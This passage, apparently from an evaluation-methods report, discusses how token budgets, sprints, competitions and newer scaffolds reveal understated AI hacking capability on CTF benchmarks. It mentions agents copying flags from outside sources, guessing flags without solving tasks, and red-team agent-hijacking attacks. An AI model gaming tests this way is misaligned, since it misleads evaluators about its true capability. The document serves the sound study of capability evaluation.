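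AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation for the steady rise. The tokens an agent needs for a task grow roughly in step with the time a skilled human needs. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and each increase in the budget lets agents complete more of them. The variation around this trend is large, and AISI has checked the trend only for cyber and software tasks.

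Because the cut-off falls on the longest tasks, it has a large effect on time horizons. At 80% success, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. That is a factor of six. With AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the gap is:

4.7 × log₂(240 / 40) ≈ 12 months

The published horizon for this model was thus about a year of progress behind what an attacker with 20 times the tokens could have achieved. AISI calculated the lower figure by cutting off runs at the smaller budget, so extra attempts do not explain this difference, though they might explain the ten-month gap from Lyptus.

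The conversion to months is rough, mainly because the doubling time depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time shortens in proportion, it falls to about 2.9 months, and the same gap shrinks to less than eight months.

For current frontier models, AISI gives time horizons of roughly 2 hours and 14 hours at the two budgets, a gap that would equal about 13 months of progress. But the longest task AISI reported for this suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

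Even these figures are probably too low. AISI's simple scaffold and its token cap both lower its scores, and a larger token budget only corrects for the cap.

Testers cannot raise the token budget forever, and Irregular proposes choosing it by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At small budgets the cost per success is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for a criminal who can choose among many targets. An attacker set on one target may spend more, so a developer worried about that attacker should also test larger budgets.

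### Testing whether the curve has flattened

If a sweep ends while the score is still rising, it gives only a lower bound for anyone with a larger budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure the remaining growth by comparing the score at the token cap with the score at half the cap:

growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

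The study measures growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and treats anything below 1 as weak. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, its growth is 3/log10(2), or about 10 points. By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's 71 CTFs were still improving at 50 million tokens.

The threshold is very low for a test of this size. Five runs at each of 71 tasks make 355 runs per model. One success in the upper half of the budget amounts to growth of about 0.9 points, and two successes exceed the threshold. The rule therefore guards well against stopping too early, but it can count a curve as rising when very little is left to gain. Testers should publish the growth figure itself, preferably with an interval.

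A curve can also be flat for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found plateaus for the oldest and newest of five models. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently could not get any further, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

Sometimes scores stop rising with budget because of the test set-up. In Kassianik and colleagues' study, DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain nothing from a budget above $0.80, but the researchers had capped its runs at $0.75. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% on Cybench because it refused to continue in 106 of 117 attempts, a problem that a larger budget would hardly have fixed. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model scored 87.2%, although other conditions may have changed as well.

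Agents can also stop too soon. Both models in Seah and colleagues' exercise appeared to level off before 1 million tokens. One of them often used a tool for giving up long before it reached the limit, so its flat curve is weak evidence of what it could have done by continuing. Wei and colleagues removed the equivalent tool from their scaffold to make the agent persist.

The other model in the exercise, by contrast, ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Yet when the testers doubled the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, its success rate barely changed. Counting how often an agent hits its token limit is therefore no substitute for testing it with a higher one.

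Before accepting a plateau, testers should also try splitting the same budget across several fresh attempts, which may keep making progress where one long attempt would stall. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two approaches outside security, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Long attempts often improved faster at first, but at the largest budgets every agent system would have gained more, on average, from independent restarts.

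McFadyen and colleagues found that the best way to divide a token budget among attempts depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench, splitting the full budget of 10 million tokens into ten attempts raised the average success rate from 65.7% to 72.0%. With budgets below about 5 million tokens, a single long attempt was better. Newer models tended to benefit less from splitting because they made better use of one long attempt. The comparison did not include the cyber tasks, so the best division for hacking remains uncertain.

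Readers can check whether a score has plateaued only if they know the budget. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 gave no token budget. Wei and colleagues ask assessors to raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and to show that it has. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for each evaluation by checking when extra tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks.

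Even a real plateau applies only to the kind of effort the testers varied. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. More elaborate searches, or a scaffold built for the particular tasks, might make the curve rise again.

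## Running elicitation sprints and open competitions

An elicitation sprint looks for improvements that the testers may have overlooked, whereas a sweep varies kinds of effort they already know about. A team starts from the published set-up and gets a fixed amount of time and money to raise the model's score by any means it can find. The size of the gain shows how much the first assessment missed, and how long it took shows how hard the improvements were to find. Such an exercise is needed because, as AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, a pass rate alone does not show how much each extra unit of engineering effort would add.

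### Designing a sprint

The sponsor first chooses who takes part. A team that did not build the assessment gives better evidence of what an outsider could find, because the builders know the tasks and have already tried their best ideas. The team's members should be at least as skilled as the attacker they represent, both in security and in building agents.

A sprint's length should also match the attacker's effort, measured in working hours rather than calendar time because teams differ in size. Ten people working full-time for three months put in about 5,200 hours. One engineer working for two or three weeks puts in 80–120 hours, about 2% of that. A sprint this short can show that a published score is too low, but it can't rule out that a skilled team would do better.

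Next, the sponsor chooses the held-out tasks. It can also save a copy of the agent each week and run all the copies on these tasks after the sprint ends to see when the gains came. Suppose the published score is 40% and the copies from four successive weeks score 52%, 58%, 60% and 60%. The published score was 20 points too low, and the team gained 12 of those points in the first week. If the copies had scored 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, the total gain would be the same, but a longer sprint would probably have raised the score further.

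Old public tasks are risky to use in a sprint, especially once the team starts adding tools. When Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave an existing agent web search in *CTFusion*, its success rate on competition tasks from 2017 to 2023 rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly from an outside source. A sprint team that didn't check the logs could have mistaken the higher score for a near-doubling in capability from a single change.

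Tasks from a live competition mostly avoid the problem of leaked solutions because nobody has published any yet. Lee and colleagues built software that enters several agents under one team account, so testers can use live events without crowding the scoreboard. In five competitions in 2025, their agents solved 6.3% of the challenges, compared with 14.4% on the old benchmark. Leaked solutions seem to explain part of the difference, because telling the agent not to use prior knowledge of the old tasks cut its score on them by 29%. The live challenges may also have been harder.

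During the sprint, the team logs every change, the reason for it and its effect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to keep a record of discarded settings and the full logs of each run, labelled by purpose so that nobody confuses a debugging run with a final one. The team should also record the hours and money spent up to each change, so that it can plot the score against effort.

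The hardest decision is when to stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that further improvement is always possible and calls the right amount of elicitation an open question. The sponsor can still fix the budget in advance and report whether the score was rising when the budget ran out. Stopping after a set number of hours without a gain costs less but risks missing an idea that would have come a week later. AISI has released a tool called optstop that saves computing power by ending repeated runs once an estimate is precise or stable enough, but it does not tell a team when to stop looking for improvements.

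### The few efforts on record

Few organisations publish the hours, gains and stopping point of a sprint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one developer's framework with linking elicitation effort to attackers' resources and naming several techniques, but says it should give more detail on those resources and on how much computing power goes into further training. No title on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announces a timed sprint.

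Developers and evaluators rarely publish how much work they put into elicitation, but METR does in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It reports spending two to three engineer-weeks each on OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and making at most minor changes to the scaffold for every other model. METR calls the results a reasonable lower bound. The figure doesn't include how much the work improved performance, so it can't show whether a fourth week would have helped.

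Government testers have run something close to a sprint, although it measured a model's resistance to attack, not its hacking skill. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that its AI centre and AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had resisted known agent hijacking attacks well. The team developed new attacks on a random subset of tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. The attack success rate rose sharply, so the model had done well earlier partly because the attacks were old.

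Anthropic came close to logging a sprint when it entered Claude in PicoCTF 2025, a ten-day competition for high-school students. It plotted Claude's score over time and marked which tools the model had. Progress was slowest while a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window, and much faster once Claude could use Kali Linux, an operating system with security programs preinstalled. Claude finished with 32 of 41 challenges solved, in the top 3%. The comparison between tools is loose because the set of unsolved challenges changed as Claude progressed, but it shows that a chat-only test would have badly understated the model.

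### Palisade's two competitions

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, spent five weeks on their InterCode-CTF work. Palisade then tried giving this kind of work to outsiders. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report on AI tracks at two CTF events in March 2025, both run with Hack The Box, a hacking-practice platform. They propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for whoever gets the best performance from AI on a set of tasks.

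The first event, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Teams had 48 hours and shared a prize pool of $7,500, the total the paper reports in bounties. Of 403 registered teams, 158, including six AI teams, solved at least one challenge. Palisade, one of the six, ran two agents, so seven appear in the results.

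The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger, with 8,129 human teams competing over five days. Its 62 challenges were also more varied. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first event, but only one took part alongside it, and the two teams entered four agents in total.

| Agent | Origin and effort | AI vs. Humans: solved of 20 (rank) | Cyber Apocalypse: solved of 62 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
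| CAI | Start-up's own scaffold, about 500 hours | 19 (20th) | 20 (859th) |
| Palisade Claude Code | Off-the-shelf coding agent with a CTF prompt | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | Entry from a frontier AI lab | 19 (30th) | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | One person adapting existing tools, 17 hours | 19 (33rd) | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 (34th) | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual entrant | 14 (65th) | Did not enter |
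| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade's earlier agent | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
| Palisade Aider | Palisade's trial of another coding agent | Did not enter | 3 (2,953rd) |

CAI ranked in the top 5% at the first event and roughly the top 10% at the second. Many registered teams solved nothing, though. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, CAI ranked in the top 13% at the first event and the top 21% at the second.

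Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon. For each challenge, Hack The Box measured how long the median participant took from first opening the files to submitting the flag. AI solved about half of the challenges that took the median participant around one hour. Compared with the top 1% of human teams, the time horizon was 1.3 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

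The figure is higher for the top teams, which is odd because faster humans should make the same challenges count as shorter. One possible reason is that the clock measures elapsed time, including any time a team spent on other challenges after opening the files. The paper claims only that the estimates stay within the same order of magnitude whichever human teams it uses. Each challenge counts as solved or unsolved by AI, so the figure doesn't mean that any one agent would succeed in half its attempts at an hour-long task.

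### What the bounty measured

An in-house effort reflects one team's assumptions about how to build an agent, but in Palisade's events each entrant chose its own model, scaffold and budget. The challenges were new, so nobody could tune an agent on them beforehand. Anthropic, which entered several competitions in 2025, notes that a few days is also too short to update or improve a model. A competition therefore measures what entrants can already do, rather than the improvement that a sprint measures.

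The first event is weaker evidence for crowdsourcing than the rankings make it seem. The best outside entrant solved 19 of the 20 challenges, but so did Palisade's own off-the-shelf coding agent. Palisade had set the difficulty expecting React&Plan to solve about half the challenges, and React&Plan solved 14. Some of the surprise therefore came from Palisade's poor forecast rather than from anything the outsiders had found.

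At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI, an outside entry, solved 20 of 62 challenges (32%). Without it, the best AI result would have been 5 (8%). Palisade explains that its own agents could not properly interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. A careful in-house team might have noticed and fixed this, but Palisade is experienced at elicitation and still entered agents with the flaw.

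CAI won $750 for coming first among the AI teams at the first event, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the CAI team's own paper. That is about $1.50 an hour for roughly 500 hours of work. The prize didn't pay for the scaffold, so the bounty mostly revealed work the team had done for other reasons. Bounties are therefore a cheap way to find existing improvements, but Palisade's results don't show that a small prize will produce new ones.

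Some of the strongest commercial agents may also have been missing from the competition, which makes its result a lower bound on what the market could do. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted. CAI took part without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the start-ups already had customers or could prove themselves in bug bounty programmes, where companies pay for reports of flaws in their software.

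In November 2024, the UK government's AISI opened a bounty for new evaluations of autonomous AI and for scaffolds that it could buy or license. It expected to pay £100–200 per development hour for a successful evaluation task, or £3,000–15,000 in total. At that hourly rate, CAI's scaffold would have cost £50,000–100,000, many times Palisade's prize pool.

AISI asked for scaffolds in a form that runs on its own testing software. A sponsor who receives a scaffold can run it alongside the published set-up, with a chosen model and budget, and measure the elicitation gap directly. Palisade's leaderboard cannot give this figure because entrants used different models. An agent might have won because of a better model, a better scaffold or more tokens.

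### How far to trust the standings

A competition's top score is also the best of several entries, so it has the same selection error as the best score from many scaffolds. Only six AI teams took part in AI vs. Humans, which limits this error. The ceiling effect was a bigger problem. Four agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges and none solved them all, so the event could not show whether CAI's 500 hours had produced a stronger agent than Imperturbable's 17 hours.

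Speed determined the ranking because the scores were tied. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 19 challenges and came 30th, the same result as the FCT entry in Palisade's table. The researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment and started the run 32 minutes late. According to Anthropic, Claude would otherwise have come first among the AI teams.

The published counts don't quite agree either. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) lists eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges, while Palisade lists seven agents, four of which solved 19. Hack The Box also says that 19 human teams solved every challenge, which explains why the fastest AI team could rank no higher than 20th.

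The choice of challenges matters even more. Palisade wanted the first event to be easy to enter, so it used only challenges that agents could solve on their own machines. Within a month of that event, Anthropic entered Claude in PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest competitions in the field. Claude solved nothing in either, but neither did about 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF. A top-5% finish is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the event was and who entered.

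*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a more controlled design. The researchers ran 12 combinations of agent and model on fresh challenges from a live competition. The strongest would have placed second among the top ten human teams, at a cost of $96.32. Because the study crossed agents with models, it could separate the effect of the agent design from that of the model. Performance varied sharply between agent designs, but with weaker models all the designs scored similarly low. The method keeps the advantage of new tasks, although it tests only the agents that the researchers think to include.

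### Later competitions

AI entrants have since won at least one small event. In November 2025, a team using an autonomous system came first in a four-hour competition at Florida State University, solving 26 challenges to the best human team's 24. The system used a general-purpose model and off-the-shelf tools. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026), which describes the system, says the win demonstrates feasibility, not statistical superiority over human experts.

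The same month, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes an analysis of 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents. People supervised the agents, so the results measure a human and an AI together. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

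Part of that narrowing may be another ceiling effect, because no team can solve challenges at 3.2 times the rate of one that already solves a third of them. The human side also had eight times as many teams, so it had more chances to produce a winner. Teams chose whether to use AI, and the more skilled or committed ones may have been more likely to try it, which would exaggerate the benefit of the agents.

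Results from 2026 are mixed. At Codegate, a Korean competition held in July, an AI entrant took part in the finals for the first time and placed 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). One entrant's low rank is weak evidence about what the best models could have done with a better scaffold or a larger budget. The Israeli start-up Tenzai claims that its AI beat 99% of 125,000 human competitors across six competitions, according to OODA Loop's *This Startup's AI Beat 99% Of Humans In Six Elite Hacking Competitions*. That is a company's account of its own product, and such a percentile can overstate the AI's ability if many of the competitors barely took part.

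Competitions may also be losing their human baseline. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used agents in the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, another Hack The Box event. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025. The challenges, the entrants and their tools had all changed, and Hack The Box says its data cannot separate their effects.

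## Re-testing older models with newer scaffolds

Competition entrants choose both their model and their scaffold, so the standings can't show how much either contributed. Testers can separate the two by taking a model with a published score and running it again on the same tasks in a newer scaffold. Because the model hasn't changed, any genuine gain was available when the first score came out, at least to somebody who could have built the better scaffold. A re-test is therefore the cleanest way to find out in hindsight how much an assessment missed.

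### Splitting a gain between model and scaffold

Often both the model and the scaffold have changed between two published scores. Explaining the rise then takes four scores, one for each combination. Here is an invented example:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 40% |
| New model | 35% | 75% |

The rise from 20% to 75% splits into three parts:

total gain = model gain + scaffold gain + interaction

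- model gain (in the old scaffold) = 35 − 20 = 15 points
- scaffold gain (with the old model) = 40 − 20 = 20 points
- interaction = 75 − 35 − 40 + 20 = 20 points

The interaction is the part of the combined gain that remains after subtracting the separate gains from the new model and the new scaffold. It is positive when the new model can use tools that the old one could not. It is negative when the new model and the new scaffold fix the same weakness, or when the score is already close to 100%.

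In the example, the old model's published score was 20 points too low. If the developer had also tested the new model in the old scaffold, the new model's score would have been 40 points too low, because it also benefits from the interaction. A gap measured on an old model can therefore be a poor guide to the gap for its successor.

The split between model gain and scaffold gain also depends on a convention. If the testers average the model gain over both scaffolds and the scaffold gain over both models, they get 25 and 30 points, which divides the interaction equally between the two. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, reports the interaction separately and adds a fourth part, the variation between repeated runs, which matters when the differences are small. On coding benchmarks, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that changing the scaffold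 altered about as many task outcomes as running the same scaffold again.

Many studies have only some of the four scores. McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI with the same scaffold, prompts and budgets, which measures the model gain but not the scaffold gain. EVMBench, a security test for programs that run on blockchains, mostly paired each model with its own developer's scaffold, so its scores mix the two gains. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) therefore ran three models in all three of its scaffolds.

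### InterCode-CTF from 29% to 95%

Scores on InterCode-CTF rose quickly enough to look like a large elicitation gap. In 2023, *Language Agents as Hackers* reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks, and concluded that language agents could not perform multi-step security tasks without further work. Three more scores followed in 2024, each from a different set-up.

In March, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their best model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, solved 24 of 81 tasks, or 29%. Google's report on that model family, *Gemini* (2023), describes CTF tests in which the models could use a command line.

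In September, Abramovich and colleagues reported 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, a scaffold built for security work. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes EnIGMA as giving a model tools for debugging programs, translating them back into readable code and communicating with remote servers. EnIGMA limits spending to $3 per task.

In December, Turtayev and colleagues reported that their agent solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. GPT-4o chose the actions, and o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model, did the planning. The agent had five attempts of 30 turns each.

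These percentages also cover different sets of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, including two that required the model to look at images, while EnIGMA's score counts all 100. Counting the omitted tasks as failures would lower their agent's score to 81%, 9 points ahead of EnIGMA instead of 23. They also write that DeepMind left out the same 15 tasks and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks, not 81, so the list of exclusions is uncertain.

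The rise from 29% to 95% therefore mixes different models, scaffolds, numbers of attempts and tasks. Runs with a single model are much more informative. When Turtayev and colleagues put GPT-4o in InterCode's original scaffold, it solved 26 of their 85 tasks with one attempt and 43 with ten. In their own scaffold, with GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 with five attempts.

The same model's score rose from 31% to 93%, a gain of 53 tasks. Giving the model ten attempts in the old scaffold accounts for 17 of those tasks. The other 36, or 42 percentage points, came from the better scaffold, which allowed only half as many attempts. Using o1-preview for planning added just two tasks.

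The old scaffold also ranked the models misleadingly. With one attempt, GPT-4o solved 14 fewer tasks than the older GPT-4, so anyone who saw only those scores might have concluded that GPT-4o was worse at hacking.

Turtayev and colleagues measured the 31% baseline themselves, and no developer had published it as an assessment of GPT-4o. The 62-point difference therefore shows how much the baseline scaffold could miss, but not how far an official report understated the model.

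A second same-model comparison removes the effect of retries. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for GPT-4 Turbo with one attempt at each of the 100 tasks. The model solved 39 with InterCode's scaffold and 73 with CTFAgent, the paper's own scaffold.

CTFAgent adds two things: a database of security knowledge that the model can consult, and a more interactive environment with better tools. The database alone brought the score to 61 and the environment alone to 59. The same sum as before, applied to two parts of a scaffold, gives:

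34 = 22 (database) + 20 (environment) − 8 (interaction)

The negative interaction means the gains from the two improvements partly overlapped. Adding their separate gains would have predicted 81 solved tasks instead of 73.

Ji and colleagues then gave o1-preview the 27 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo had failed, and it solved 11. In Turtayev and colleagues' tests, o1-preview had beaten GPT-4 by nine tasks in the old scaffold. On this benchmark, a much better scaffold raised scores more than a newer model did, by 34 to 42 points compared with about 11. The comparison is slightly biased against the newer model because CTFAgent had left only 27 tasks unsolved.

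None of this work re-tested Gemini 1.0, so nobody knows how much of Google's 29% was due to weak elicitation. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), Gemini Ultra 1.0 only marginally outperformed Lemur-70B-Chat, an open-weight model from Salesforce. Researchers could therefore test for weak elicitation indirectly by running Lemur in a current scaffold and seeing how much its score rises.

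Google continued to use the benchmark. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74 out of 76 with a simple scaffold and several attempts per task, and calls the tasks too easy. It also treats poor results on its CTF suites as ruling out the ability to fully automate attacks. GPT-4o's rise from 31% to 93% shows that such an inference can be badly wrong when the scaffold is weak. Google has some protection against this error because it allows 5 to 30 attempts and sets its alert thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous.

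### Project Naptime and CyberSecEval 2

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests released in April 2024, is a better example of a published assessment that was too low. Two of its categories concern errors in how programs handle memory. In the buffer overflow tests, the model has to supply an input that makes a program print a score it could not normally reach. In the advanced memory corruption tests, the input has to crash the program. Models earn between 0 and 1 on each test, with partial credit.

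Meta showed each model a program's source code and asked for an answer without letting it use tools, try out inputs or write down any reasoning. The best average scores were 0.05 on buffer overflows and 0.24 on memory corruption. Meta concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's security research team, published a re-test. Their scaffold, Naptime, let the model browse the code, run Python and watch the program in a debugger. An automatic verifier checked each answer, and an attempt could have up to 16 steps. They also reran Meta's original prompt so that they could compare the two set-ups directly. These are the buffer overflow scores:

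| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt, so retries did not cause the gain. More attempts with Meta's prompt would not have reached 0.71 either. The successes in repeated runs with that prompt were all partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50.

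All four scores needed for the split are available for the two OpenAI models. With one attempt, the total gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo with Meta's prompt to GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime is 0.70. Changing only the model adds 0.01, changing only the scaffold adds 0.03, and the interaction between the two accounts for the remaining 0.66. Almost none of the difference between the models was visible in Meta's set-up, and GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly use the better scaffold.

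The wording of the task may explain part of that interaction. The prompt didn't include an instruction to exploit a vulnerability, which seemed to hurt the smaller models' performance. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence with that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly, which would move some of the interaction into the scaffold gain.

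The memory corruption result needs more careful reading. The headline rise was from 0.24 to 0.76, but the 0.24 was not GPT-4 Turbo's score. That model had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, and three changes then raised it:

1. A more sensitive way of detecting crashes doubled the score to 0.32, with no change to the agent.
2. Allowing 20 attempts brought it to 0.42.
3. Naptime, also with 20 attempts, brought it to 0.76.

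There was also an unintended, much easier way to crash many of the test programs. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 in Naptime, both with 20 attempts and the better detection. The scaffold therefore accounted for 23 points, less than half of the headline gain. With one attempt it accounted for only 6 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime (0.22) than with Meta's prompt (0.27).

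Google's team had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, so at least one group was already developing a much stronger set-up when Meta published its low scores. A capable attacker could have been doing the same. Naptime had not reached the limit either, since doubling the number of steps to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the uncorrected tests from 0.60 to 0.76.

Both tests are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo got a perfect score in the buffer overflow category, so later models cannot improve on it, and crashing a short program reveals little about models that can break into a hardened simulated network. Meta has also changed its method. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes exploitation tests in which an agent can use a command line and Python. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* recounts how Naptime became Big Sleep, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro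 to find an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

### When model and scaffold change together

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports an equally sharp rise, but nobody can divide it in this way. The firm keeps a private set of expert-written tasks. On the hard ones, which involve steps such as chaining several vulnerabilities, the success rate stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then reached roughly 60% by late autumn.

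The tasks stayed the same, but each point on the curve is an average over the best models of the time, run in whatever scaffold Irregular was then using. The firm attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data, and changes in scaffolds and tools, but gives no separate figures for them.

Irregular published only the top-left and bottom-right scores in the two-by-two table, so its curve doesn't show how the models of mid-2025 would have scored in the autumn scaffold. If they would still have scored near zero, the earlier assessment was accurate for them, and attackers at the time got no capability from them that the test had missed. If they would have scored 40%, the assessment badly understated what they could do.

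Testing a mid-2025 model in the autumn scaffold and an autumn model in the earlier scaffold would settle most of this. Irregular is in a good position to run both tests because its tasks are private, so solutions are less likely to have spread in the meantime.

### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

Later re-tests of older models show smaller and less consistent gains than the 2024 work. Lee and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NYU CTF Bench, a set of university-level challenges. They used two scaffolds, EnIGMA and the newer D-CIPHER, which divides the work among several agents.

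*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares published scores on this benchmark, 19.0% for D-CIPHER and 13.5% for EnIGMA, and attributes the 5.5-point difference to D-CIPHER's design. Lee and colleagues instead found that EnIGMA scored higher with every model, by 5.0 points with GPT-4.1, 4.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These differences are ten tasks or fewer, so chance may explain some of them. But they make it hard to trust a scaffold gain calculated by subtracting one paper's score from another's. They also show that a newer scaffold is not always better, and re-testing with a poor one will make the original assessment look more accurate than it was.

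Open-weight models suit re-tests especially well because anyone can run the same parameters years later. Zhuo and colleagues ran several of them in an updated version of EnIGMA, allowing one attempt of up to 40 turns at each of 91 of the InterCode tasks. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 2024, solved 68%, and its successor of the same size, Qwen3-32B, solved 66%.

In this scaffold, the newer model did no better than the older one, which came close to the original EnIGMA result of 72%. The closest earlier result is the 58% that Wei and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-32B-Coder in a different scaffold. The 10-point difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone, because the Coder and Instruct models were trained differently and the two studies used different tasks.

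Older models have also improved on tasks outside security. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects reported results for GPT-4o on a test of fixing software bugs, which range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold.

### Where a re-test can mislead

Published re-tests probably overstate the typical gap, because researchers tend to choose assessments whose scores already look too low. Turtayev and colleagues set out to improve on DeepMind's 29%, and Glazunov and Brand thought Meta's set-up was unrealistically difficult. Researchers who re-tested a careful assessment and found no gain would have less reason to publish. The average gap in the known cases therefore can't simply be used to correct every published score.

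The people who build the newer scaffold also usually know the tasks. Turtayev and colleagues installed programs the model had tried to use, and tuned their agent on the same 85 tasks used for the final score. Ji and colleagues wrote hints for problems they had watched models run into. An attacker facing an unfamiliar target would not have this advantage.

Such tuning does not seem to explain most of the gains, though. Turtayev and colleagues' agent solved only three fewer tasks without the extra programs. In the picoCTF 2024 competition, CTFAgent solved 19 challenges, while the scaffold that came with the NYU benchmark solved 12.

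Leaked solutions are a more complicated problem. A model with fixed parameters cannot learn solutions that appear after its training, which is an advantage over testing a new model on old tasks. But the new scaffold may let it search the web, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment web search mostly led to copied flags. More turns may also help the model recall a solution from its training data. While working on one InterCode task, Turtayev and colleagues' agent used a web address from a different task.

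In the check, their agent guessed nine flags without doing the work, which allows a rough correction for leakage. If we treat all nine as leaked and subtract them from GPT-4o's 79 tasks in the new scaffold but not from its 43 in the old one, the gain is still 27 tasks. This correction doesn't cover cases where the model remembered a method but not the flag.

Testers can look for such cases by altering the tasks. *Capture the Flags* (2026) rewrites the programs in old challenges so that the code looks different but behaves the same way. These changes should lower a model's score more if it relies on a memorised solution than if it understands the flaw.

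Keeping a hosted model the same is harder over years than within a single sweep, because the company may withdraw the old version. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in physics, notes that providers offering the same named model may use different system instructions or handle long inputs differently. It records the exact version, the provider and the mode of access. The user's account may matter too. Kassianik and colleagues kept separate results for each GPT-5.6 model from before and after OpenAI verified their account. Developers can avoid these problems by keeping their own retired models and re-testing them whenever they adopt a new scaffold.

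The ceiling effect can also hide gains from better scaffolds. Turtayev and colleagues' best agent left only four tasks unsolved, so their more elaborate search had almost no room to improve. *HarnessX* (2026), which uses a model to improve scaffolds automatically, reports the same problem outside security. On one test, GPT-5.4 gained 14.5 points, while a small model that started at 93.5% gained 1.1.

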